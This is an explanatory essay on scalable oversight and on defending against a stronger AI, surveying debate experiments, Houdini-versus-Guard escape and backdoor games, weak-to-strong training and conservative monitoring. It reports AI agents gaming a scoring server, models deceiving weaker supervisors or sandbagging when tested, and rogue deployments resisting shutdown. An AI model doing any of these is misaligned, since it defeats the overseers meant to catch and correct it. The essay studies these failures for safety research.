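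This has happened even to programmers who had proved their software secure. In 2018 researchers revealed Spectre, an attack that could steal secrets from most modern processors by measuring how long memory took to respond. It could work even when the program under attack had no mistakes in it. The programmers had assumed in their proofs that the processor didn't leak information this way.

A stronger designer makes this problem worse, because it may know better than the checkers where their model is wrong. Without making a false statement, it could hand over a design that has a valid proof but will fail because of something the model leaves out. It wouldn't need to be hostile to do this. The search for gravitational-wave detectors exploited gaps in its scoring only because it was optimising hard. Better measurements would close some of these gaps, so checking a new physical technology is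 limited by the need for experiments, just as inventing it is. And for a property such as "harmless to people", nobody has a good enough model of the human body and society to begin the proof.

A proof can be correct even if nobody understands it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 in response to this problem. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and named, and each needs a video in which an author explains the paper. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The two previous conferences received about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 had 1,665 by November.

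A proof that nobody understands is good enough for someone who only wants a true theorem. An engineer usually needs someone to understand the proof, because someone has to notice when the machine no longer meets the theorem's conditions. The STOC rules are an attempt to ration human understanding, on the assumption that it is scarce. The video is a sensible test. An author could learn a good explanation from the AI that wrote the proof, but that hardly matters if the author understands the proof by the end.

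### Is containment mathematically impossible?

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no program can always determine whether another program would harm people. The argument relies on Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If someone had a perfect checker for harm, they could take any harmless program and add a harmful instruction at the end. The new program would cause harm if the original program stopped, but not if it ran forever. Checking the new program for harm would therefore reveal whether the original stops, which Turing proved no program can always do.

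The proof correctly rules out a program that gives the right answer about every possible program, but it has very little to do with superintelligence. The same reasoning rules out a perfect checker for whether programs, including simple ones written by students, will ever delete a file. Programmers still check software successfully because they don't need an answer for every possible program.

A checker can also reject whatever it can't confirm. Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, does this with small programs that users ask it to run inside its core. It rejects a program unless it can confirm that the program will finish and will stay within its own memory. This means it rejects some harmless programs, and programmers have to rewrite them more simply. People could likewise accept a superintelligence's designs only in a form they could check. Turing's theorem doesn't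 rule this out, but people might have to give up many of the best designs, and a competitor who skipped the check could use them.

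## What happens when weak models oversee strong ones in experiments?

Nobody has a superintelligence to test oversight on, so researchers let a weaker AI model stand in for the human overseer and a stronger one for the superintelligence. They mostly choose tasks with known answers so that they can count how often the overseer is right. The theory of debate assumes ideal players and conveniently structured arguments, so these experiments are the main evidence on what real models and people do.

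### Judges who hadn't read the story

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories the judges couldn't see. Each story was about 5,000 words long, and each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Two AI debaters who had read the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They could quote from the story, and a program confirmed which quotations were genuine.

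For comparison, the team tried consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Help for the judge | Model judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

The team then made the AI systems more persuasive by having them write up to 16 versions of each argument and keep the one most likely to convince a judge. Judges became less accurate with more persuasive consultants but more accurate with more persuasive debaters, because persuasiveness helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one. This is encouraging because a superintelligence would presumably be very persuasive.

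But these judges lacked only the story. The strongest model judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was the same model as the best debaters and would have needed little help if it could have read the text. Someone checking a superintelligence's reactor, by contrast, can read every page of the design and still not understand it.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with judges that were weaker than the debaters, and included tasks in which the judge and debaters had the same information. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, on every task when the consultant's side was chosen at random. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when there was no such text. Strong debaters can clearly pass on facts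 to a weaker judge, but there is much less evidence that they can make up for its weaker reasoning.

### When the AI is usually right

A consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time is also easy to distrust. A real AI adviser would be right far more often, and people would get used to agreeing with it.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) tested this on 192 people recruited online. The questions were difficult, and GPT-4 could answer 75% of them correctly. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, discussed the question with GPT-4 and then estimated again. Half of them first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers. Those arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

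In a second study, participants checked GPT-4's long answers by searching online, and some also had GPT-4's guidance on how to research its claims. After their research, both groups were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. The participants had no specialist knowledge and used a 2023 model, so engineers with better tools might do better, although checking a superintelligence's work would be outside their expertise too.

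Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more hopeful 2022 study, in which people chatting with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. They suggest that some of the gains on factual questions may have come from people answering what they knew and trusting the model on the rest. If someone is certain of 30 answers out of 100 and the model gets three-quarters of any set right, this strategy scores about 82, even if the person never catches a mistake by questioning the model. Once the model also gets those 30 right, the person adds nothing. Participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly, though this may be because they talked longer about the harder ones.

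Average accuracy is a poor measure of oversight for the same reason. If an AI produced a thousand good designs and one deadly one, a checker who approved everything would be right 99.9% of the time.

### Houdini and the Guard

Most of these studies tested oversight at one or two gaps in ability, but the argument about superintelligence concerns what happens as the gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having 14 language models play four games against one another. In each game, one model, called the Guard, is the overseer, and the other, called Houdini, tries to get past it.

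- In Mafia, Houdini is the secret killer among five villagers played by the Guard. Houdini removes one villager each night, and each day the survivors discuss who it might be and vote to remove a suspect.
- In Debate, Houdini argues both sides of a question and the Guard has to pick the right one.
- In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a flaw in a computer program and the Guard inspects the program for one.
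- In Wargames, Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays the company's monitor. A third model, the Narrator, decides what happens over five imaginary months.

Engels and colleagues gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. An Elo rating is a score from chess, in which the difference between two players predicts how often each wins. The Guard's chance of winning is

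p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G is the Guard's rating and E_H is Houdini's. Equal ratings give each side 50%. If the Guard is 400 points behind, the power of ten is 10¹, so p is 1/11, or 9.1%.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected a rising line with a plateau at each end, because a model that can't follow the rules of a game gains nothing from being slightly cleverer, and neither does one that already plays perfectly.

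One experiment used a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by bringing the total to 1, 6, 11, 16 and then 21. The weakest models played badly. Among the middle models, those with more general ability played better. The best models had found the winning strategy, so more general ability didn't improve their play. Some of the weaker models didn't fit the trend well.

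The upper plateau matters for oversight because if a Guard can reach perfect play in a game that favours it, even a superintelligent Houdini can't do any better against it. A program that checks formal proofs is in roughly this position. But for the four oversight games, Engels and colleagues assumed that both sides would keep improving.

Ability helped the Guard more than it helped Houdini in three of the games. In Debate and Wargames, more able Houdinis did hardly any better than weak ones. This is expected in Debate, because a stronger model improves both debaters at once. The exception was Backdoor Code, where Houdini gained more from ability. Stronger Houdinis gained there mostly by producing flaws that worked, and the Guard found those flaws no harder to spot.

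Wargames is the hardest to interpret, because the Narrator, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, determines who wins. In 12% of the games, it introduced a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma for the AI to manipulate. She seems to be a character from a chatbot role-playing site, so the results may depend partly on the kind of story Gemini tends to write. Also, an AI that can describe a clever escape might fail to carry it out.

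From the fitted lines, Engels and colleagues predicted how often a Guard would succeed against an opponent 400 points above it in general ability:

| Game | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would win half of the debates, so a 51.7% win rate is barely better than no oversight. In the other games, the Guard nearly always loses.

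When two models are 400 points apart, people prefer the stronger one's answer about ten times out of eleven, and a superintelligence might be much further ahead than that. The predictions for a 400-point gap also go beyond the data, because the models in the study were rated from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of only 274 points. The experiments ended in April 2025, and all of these models are now far behind the best. If ability helps the Guard more in most games, two stronger models 400 points apart would give the Guard a better chance than two weaker models with the same gap, but nobody has shown that the lines continue that far.

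### Does a chain of overseers help?

Those predictions already allow for the usual remedy for a large gap, which is nested oversight. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which people then trust to oversee the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If a point of general ability is worth a point in the game to both sides, the chance that the whole chain works is

p = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

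where D is the total gap, n is the number of steps, and A is how many points the game favours the overseer by when both sides are equally able. For a gap of 400 points:

| Steps | Neither side favoured | Overseer favoured by 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |

In the even game, each of two 200-point steps succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only 5.8% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. Smaller steps don't solve this, because the overseer would win only half the time even against an equal, and every extra step is another chance to lose. When the game favours the overseer, two steps that each succeed 76% of the time beat a single attempt. Three steps do worse than two, because the extra chance to fail outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps.

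Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is always best in the even game. If the game is extremely favourable to the overseer, the best number of steps is about one for every 174 points of the gap, or about nine for a gap of 1,500 points. Nested oversight therefore works best on tasks where the overseer would easily beat an equal opponent, such as confirming a proof, but perhaps not spotting a liar in a conversation.

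The calculation is also optimistic in assuming that a model that fails to get past its overseer is fit to oversee the next model. Catching the killer in Mafia doesn't show that the killer can be trusted, and even a model that behaved well under supervision might not be a reliable supervisor. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the steps may depend on each other, so that an early mistake makes later ones more likely.

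They also worked out how long people could expect to keep control if they had to repeat the process. Suppose each round has a probability f of failing permanently, and rounds come at intervals of τ. The time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

t = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − f)

If f is 1% and a new generation of AI arrives every six months, this half-life is 69 rounds, or about 34 years. With a new generation every month, it is less than six years. If f is 10%, it is a little over three years with a new generation every six months. The formula assumes that the risk stays the same each round, which seems optimistic if the gap is widening, though people might also get better at oversight.

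By comparison, American rules require the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 a year. An overseer would need an Elo rating 1,600 points above its opponent's to fail only once in 10,000 games. No overseer in these experiments had an advantage close to that.

### Weak teachers and strong students

In these games, the strong model's abilities and habits are fixed, but an overseer could also help to train the model. Weak-to-strong generalisation means training a strong model on a weak model's labels in the hope that it does better than its teacher. This can work because the strong model may already understand the task and need only a hint about what people want. A child who points at birds, with a few mistakes, can show an ornithologist that the task is to find birds. But if the child also points at every bat, the ornithologist may conclude that the task is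 to find anything that flies.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Then they trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could possibly do. Their measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

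gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (best possible − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap across 22 sets of language tasks when its teacher was about as able as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Training the student to be confident in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed, raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and strongest student. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when the teacher was close to them in ability, but almost nothing with the weakest teachers.

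The student did worst at predicting which of a chatbot's answers people would prefer, usually recovering only about 10%. This task is also the closest to how companies train their models to behave, so the good results on language tasks are less reassuring than they look.

Burns and colleagues also tried a chain of models. On chess, they passed the labels up through two models of intermediate size before training the largest, which did much better than when it learned directly from the weakest. The same method helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on predicting people's preferences. This fits the calculations about nested oversight, since chess was the task on which small gaps between models were much easier to cross than large ones.

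Students also copied their teachers' mistakes if they trained for too long. When the gap between student and teacher was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had trained on every example once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. The teacher has to be accurate on new examples, its confidence has to match its accuracy, and the student mustn't fit the teacher's labels too closely.

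Burns and colleagues point out two differences from the real problem that could make these results too optimistic. First, GPT-4 was trained on a vast amount of text by people much better at these tasks than its teacher, so the right answers were already familiar to it. A superintelligence's best ideas would have no human examples. Second, a superintelligence would be very good at predicting people, and might learn to give the answers its human teachers would approve of instead of the true ones.

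### Nine Claudes and a scoring server

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had used AI to research weak-to-strong training. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe how two of them first spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small Chinese models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum, while a server scored each method they submitted. They recovered 97% of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000.

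Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also worked on tasks the agents hadn't practised on. It recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, the gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance. They tested only one idea there, in a simple way, so a better attempt might succeed. So far, the 97% result applies to a student with eight times as many parameters as its teacher, on one kind of task.

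The project also tested oversight by accident, because the agents worked under a check much simpler than themselves. The agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths question was usually right and told the student to pick that. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off the results. Agents also worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score.

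Wen and colleagues caught these tricks and disqualified the results, but they hadn't predicted any of the tricks. When they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

The researchers could understand the legitimate methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. This supports Christiano's view that checking is easier than producing. Wen and colleagues don't expect this to last, though. They think that if people reward AIs that do research only for results, the methods will eventually become hard to verify.

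### Small models watching a larger one

An overseer doesn't always need to be the stronger model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested how well one model could detect another's mistakes. On multiple-choice exam questions, a checker of the same size from a different family did as well as a much stronger one, probably because its weaknesses differed from those of the model it checked. On open-ended trivia questions, a stronger checker helped because it had learned facts that the other model hadn't. These mistakes were unintentional, and a model trying to mislead its checker might choose errors that the checker would share.

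Capable monitors can also miss things that are easy to see. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports that nine language models scored on average 39 percentage points below the best achievable result on a monitoring task. A 20-line program reached that result by checking whether each value belonged to the requested field. The models scored at least 99.7% when the researchers told them what to compare. The more capable models weren't noticeably better than the rest, although with only nine models the study could have detected only a large difference. The monitors failed mainly because they didn't know what to look for, which is also Wentworth's explanation for the faults in his household goods. This is harder to fix when the designer is smarter than whoever writes the instructions.

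Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, accept that weak overseers will miss things and try to guarantee a limit on the harm. In their main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each of 300 real software bugs, each with a different amount of effort. The quickest fix was always written honestly and served as a safe fallback. The most thorough one had an even chance of containing a flaw that the researchers had told Sonnet to hide. Ten copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then scored each fix without knowing what kind of flaw to expect.

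A simple program chose the fix with the highest value of

usefulness − λ × concern

Concern is the total difference between the overseers' scores for that fix and their scores for the fallback, and λ sets how cautious the program is. After every choice, the program learned whether it had accepted a flawed fix and adjusted λ. With a target of 5% harmful choices, λ went up by 0.285 after a flawed fix and down by 0.015 after a sound one, so it took 19 sound choices to cancel one bad one. If bad choices came more often than one in 20, λ would keep rising until the program always chose the fallback, so in the long run the rate of harmful choices can't exceed the target, however clever the agent is.

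| Method | Flawed fixes accepted | Bugs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The guarantee held up well, but at the 5% target the program solved only seven more bugs than the fallback alone would have, and it accepted 15 hidden flaws to do so. Few companies would want that tradeoff. Better overseers would improve it by helping the program identify which of the thorough fixes had no hidden flaws.

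The method did better in text adventures where players could win by lying, stealing or hurting others. In one game, a 15% target cut violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing the score. But the program learned about violations there from another copy of the strong model, so the oversight didn't come only from weak models.

The guarantee also depends on somebody finding out about each harmful choice reasonably soon and without too many mistakes. The program becomes more cautious only after harm has happened, and Overman and Bayati say it isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. With a self-copying machine or an engineered virus, the first bad choice might do so much harm that becoming more cautious afterward wouldn't help.

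### Opponents that were only acting

Engels and colleagues told their Houdinis to deceive, and Overman and Bayati told Sonnet to hide flaws. A model following such instructions may not behave much like one with harmful goals of its own. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames so often that Engels and colleagues left it out. They would have preferred to train models to be hostile over time, but couldn't do that with the companies' private models.

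A real opponent could be more dangerous than these actors because it might choose when to cheat. Some leading models can now tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. If a strong model lost to its overseer on purpose, researchers would overestimate the overseer. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), which studies negotiations between mismatched models, describes earlier work in which strong models deceived weaker supervisors more as the gap between them grew. But a prompted Houdini attacks every time, and a real AI might not want to. The success rates are estimates that assume the strong model is hostile, and they don't measure how likely that is.

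Researchers also need questions with known answers to score the overseer, but people will need oversight most for questions that nobody can answer yet. The best available substitute for testing on such questions is to have non-experts act as judges and experts mark the results. That works only up to the level of the best experts, which a superintelligence would by definition exceed.

All these experiments also assume that the overseer is doing its best. Nobody can reliably verify that an AI overseer is trustworthy, and this matters more now that AI companies use their own models to supervise other models and run safety tests. If the overseer and the model it watches come from the same company and had similar training, they could easily have the same fault.

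Adding more overseers may not help much with that. Dung and Mai (2025) explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten independent safeguards, each with a one-in-ten chance of failure, would all fail together only once in ten billion times. If they all fail in the same circumstances, they fail together one time in ten. Dung and Mai compared seven safety methods, including debate and weak-to-strong training, and tentatively concluded that many of their weaknesses overlap. For example, a sudden jump in AI ability could defeat several of them at once. The ten overseers in the bug-fixing experiment were all copies of Haiku, so a trick that fooled one would probably have fooled most of the others. A panel of models from different companies would be safer, though those models have learned from much of the same text.

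## Could weaker AI defend people against a stronger AI?

If the overseers all miss the same flaw, a hostile AI may act in the world without anyone's approval. Weaker AI systems would then have to resist it rather than review its work, either by keeping it from getting computers, money and materials or by limiting the damage it did with them. If AI improves gradually, the defending systems will be only somewhat weaker than the hostile one. People would also start with some advantages that don't depend on intelligence.

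### What the defenders start with

Weaker AIs might have an advantage in numbers. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled a battle in which every fighter can shoot at every enemy. If *A* attackers each disable *a* defenders per day, and *B* defenders each disable *b* attackers per day, the attackers win when *aA*² is larger than *bB*² and lose when it is smaller. Because the numbers are squared, a side with ten times as many fighters can beat opponents who are each less than 100 times as effective. But if the defenders can't disable any attackers, like swordsmen facing bombers, they lose however many of them there are.

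Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources. The defenders would therefore need many AI systems of their own and the chips to run them.

Law-abiding people and companies would probably hold most of the world's chips at the start. How much this helps depends on the gap in software. Suppose a hostile AI controls 1% of the chips. If its software is twice as efficient as the defenders', it can do about 2% as much computing as they can. But if software efficiency doubled every two weeks, a six-month lead would make its software about 8,000 times as efficient as theirs, and it could do about 80 times as much computing.

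People also own the power stations and the buildings where AI runs, so they can switch it off. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concludes that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them very robust against people actively trying to shut them down. To overcome this advantage, an AI would need its own power and factories, or enough people willing to run them for it. Better designs alone wouldn't provide these, but people might hand over control of the machines for profit. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano guesses that less than a year separates AI that only does research from AI that controls everything, including armed robots.

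Defenders can also prepare years before an attack, for example by installing backup generators, though an AI can look for an attack that the generators don't help against. Defenders' knowledge of their own systems is a less reliable advantage. A company's engineers know which computers matter most and where they have set traps, but an AI that wrote much of the company's software may know this better than they do.

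### Starting a rook ahead

Chess gives a rough idea of how large a gap in intelligence a material advantage can offset. Yudkowsky was right that people can't beat the best engines from an equal start, but strong players have since faced versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, that start with fewer pieces. A separate group of programmers adapted these versions to play with this handicap.

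Hikaru Nakamura, then the world's second-ranked player, lost heavily to a chess engine in 2025 despite starting a knight ahead, according to The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025). He then lost again with an extra rook. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the engines on his home computers, says in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura had expected the rook to help more and was surprised by the second defeat. In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 games in which the engine gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before one won the prize.

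These were all blitz games, which last a few minutes. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a slower contest with prize money, in which each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move.

| Human's advantage | Time for each player | Human players | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | Engine won 14–2 |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | Engine won 9.5–4.5 |
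| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Grandmasters and other masters, over 400 games | Only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, 20–14 |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players, from strong amateurs to international masters | Engine won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 |

Based on the Jerusalem games, Leela Chess Zero estimates that in slow chess a player with an Elo rating of about 2,400 would break even against its engine with an extra rook, and one rated 2,600 with an extra knight. Engine rating lists put the best programs above 3,500, although the two scales don't match exactly. With equal pieces, a player rated 1,100 points below an opponent would expect to score about one point in 560 games. An extra rook makes the match even, so a material advantage can offset a very large difference in ability.

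Extra material makes up for weaker play only if the weaker player has time to think. With a rook missing, the engine performed like a player rated 2,909 in blitz but only 2,321 in the slow games. Over 60 moves, the slow time limit gives a player about 24 times as long as blitz does, but the engine still played at blitz speed. The extra time was therefore worth nearly 600 points to the humans, three times the difference between a rook and a knight by the estimates above. In a real conflict, the AI would have more time to think. Defenders would need fast AI systems of their own, or obstacles that delayed the attacker however fast it thought.

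The humans also had to play almost perfectly. Lichess, which hosted the Jerusalem games, scores the accuracy of each player's moves. Nobody won with less than 97%, and some players lost with 90 to 92%. The engine made positions so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that keeping up the tension matters much more in these games than playing the best moves, and that the engine often has to give up even more pawns to do so. In one month, the engine scored 505 points from 551 blitz games that it started without one of its knights.

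For decades, chess players thought a master with an extra rook would obviously beat any computer in a slow game. They learned they were wrong only after programmers adapted an engine to play with fewer pieces than its opponent. People could be just as wrong about how much protection their factories and power stations give them.

The results understate the defenders' success in one way, because a draw is good enough if defenders only have to survive. The humans in Jerusalem avoided defeat in 13 of their 31 games. Players in the March challenge found it fairly easy to draw by repeating moves, because the engine usually allowed this while it was far behind. But an AI that reached a standoff with people could go on improving, so the standoff might not settle the contest as a draw does in chess.

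Defenders would also have AI, so teams of people and chess engines are a closer comparison. In "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, such teams did better than the best humans or the best engines alone. Some players said they had worked out what they did better than the engine, even though it was stronger overall.

People now seem to add much less to a chess engine's play. In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move and may use engines. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an essay by a world champion, reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses. The essay's author won the 32nd with only two more, and with "considerable fortune". The small margin doesn't prove that people add nothing, because everyone has an engine and good play by both sides usually leads to a draw. But it suggests that a human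 partner makes little difference once the engine rarely makes a mistake that a person can see. The draws are more encouraging for a weaker AI, because they suggest that it could hold out against a stronger one in any contest where good defence is enough.

### Pieces that nobody has seen before

Leela can't invent a new chess piece, but an AI that could invent technology might make its opponent's extra resources useless, just as aircraft made city walls useless. Chess players can also see the whole board, while an AI might prepare for months before people knew there was a conflict. And a chess player controls every piece, while people would have to agree that there was a threat, and some might help the AI for money.

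Other differences from chess help the defenders. They can build more computers and better filters before any attack. If the attacker runs on their machines, they can inspect some of its thinking and turn the machines off. New inventions also usually need tests and equipment, which defenders can look for. The chess results are therefore most relevant to a conflict that starts soon, with technology both sides already understand, and much less relevant to one that starts after the stronger side has had years to invent.

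### Yudkowsky's sponge

Yudkowsky thinks weaker AI would fail even if it never misbehaved. In *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI publishes, he argues roughly as follows:

1. People can build an AI too weak to be dangerous, but others will later build a stronger one. He expects that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five more will be.
2. The first developer therefore has to use its AI for a "pivotal" act, one powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI.
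3. Such an act needs an AI that can do things people couldn't work out for themselves, and an AI that capable is no longer safe just because it is weak.

He compares a harmless AI to a sponge, which is also very safe but won't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. His example of an act powerful enough to prevent this is burning all the GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend it, and says it is slightly more than would be needed. He sees no reason why an act both weak and pivotal should exist, and says nobody has managed to name one.

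The first step is hard to dispute, because a defence has to work against every dangerous AI. If it has a 90% chance of stopping each of six independent attackers, it has only a 53% chance of stopping all six.

The second step assumes that a single act has to end the danger. Banks have never found an act that would end robbery, but they stay in business with locks, alarms, insurance and police. Yudkowsky would answer that a bank can survive a robbery, whereas people might not survive one successful attack by a superintelligence. He is right that this requires a much higher standard of defence. But his argument doesn't rule out that many systems, each too weak to be dangerous, could meet that standard by keeping every attacker from growing strong enough to succeed.

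Christiano also objects to a pivotal act because a company with enough power to destroy its rivals' computers could dictate terms to the whole world, and governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly they would respond. He considers ordinary political influence more likely to succeed, though he expects it to be difficult too.

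Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, comes closer to Yudkowsky's view. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he considers what would happen if good and bad human-level AI systems existed side by side. He argues that the good ones would often fail to protect people, partly because attacking can be easier than defending and partly because people wouldn't trust the good systems enough to let them do what was necessary. He doesn't expect better computer security, international cooperation or a more resilient society to solve this. In his view, that leaves drastic measures that people are unlikely to take, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building such AI, or letting friendly AI defend the world with no way for people to correct it.

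Trust would still matter even if the defenders had the better technology. A hostile AI can break into a computer as soon as it finds a way in, while a defensive AI that obeys the law may need the owner's permission to repair it. To act against a machine in another country, the defensive AI may need a court order or a treaty. Governments could give it wider powers in advance, but these would be dangerous if the defensive AI went wrong or its owner misused it.

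Some people say that only a superintelligence could stop a superintelligence. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith thinks the superhuman help people would need might instead come from many weaker or more specialised systems working together.

### Leaving less for an attacker to take

Christiano's alternative to a pivotal act is for well-behaved AI to consume the "free energy" that a hostile AI would need to grow explosively. Free energy here means opportunities that nobody has taken yet, such as unfixed software flaws or profitable work that nobody is doing. An AI that escaped today might find plenty of both. If millions of ordinary AI systems had already fixed the flaws and were doing the work, an escaped AI would have to compete with them for everything it wanted.

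Weak AI could therefore be useful long before any confrontation. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* suggests that people could deliberately limit an AI, for example by leaving some kinds of information out of its training, and still use it to patch security holes. It predicts that AI without such limits will eventually be more powerful, so the limited systems would have to do this work while they were still capable enough.

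However, ordinary AI would use up only the legal opportunities, leaving fraud and theft, which can be very profitable. A hostile AI might also need only a little money and computing power to do great harm. Christiano's idea works best against an AI that has to grow for a long time before it can attack.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin objects that the *AI 2027* scenario keeps everyone else's economic and defensive abilities roughly where they are while the hostile AI advances. He says this contradicts the scenario's own forecast that medicine will have cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. He concedes that some of his countermeasures look unrealistic in today's world on a short timescale, but the scenario is set in a world with much more advanced technology.

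He is right that a world with such medicine would also have much better defences available, but somebody would still have to pay for them and install them before the attack. *You don’t understand the offense-defense balance (pt 1)* criticises the idea that inventing defensive technology is enough for defence to win. One difficulty is that the same invention can serve both sides. A missile shield protects a peaceful country, but it also protects a country that plans to strike first and survive the retaliation. Similarly, an AI that finds software flaws helps whichever side uses it first.

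### Software patches and air filters

Defenders have advantages in computer security. They can search their own software for flaws before releasing it, and they can copy a repair to a million machines with almost no extra work. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that a superintelligence could find, and a weaker AI finds 95 of them. The attacker needs only one of the remaining five. A second copy of the same AI would miss the same five, but a different AI that also finds 95% of the flaws, and misses flaws independently of the first, would leave an average of only 0.25.

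The calculation fails when finding a flaw takes an idea that neither defender can have. HAWK's expert reviewers missed a flaw like that, but researchers using AI published it before anyone relied on the scheme. Defenders can therefore benefit from a powerful AI that finds such flaws first. They can also protect systems without clever searching, by proving that software has no flaws of a certain kind or by keeping vital machines off the internet. But hospitals and factories run a lot of old software, and many take months to install an available fix.

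Biology seems more favourable to attackers at present, because a pathogen copies itself, while people have to manufacture every dose of a vaccine, transport it and persuade someone to take it. A better vaccine designer could have saved only a few days during the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers designed a vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but regulators first authorised it for general use about eleven months later, and supplying billions of people took much longer.

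Other defences against disease don't require anyone to understand the pathogen. If each infected person infects R others on average, an outbreak shrinks once precautions prevent more than 1 − 1/R of those infections. For R = 3 that is 67%, and for R = 10 it is 90%. If cleaner indoor air prevents 60% of infections, and masks prevent 60% of the rest, together they prevent 84%, which is enough to stop an outbreak with R = 3 but not one with R = 10.

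A lead in technology would still help an attacker, who might choose a more infectious pathogen or one that spreads in some other way. But it would help less than it does against a vaccine, because a filter removes particles whatever they contain. The weaker side should therefore prefer such defences, but they need to be in place before an attack, and most buildings don't have them.

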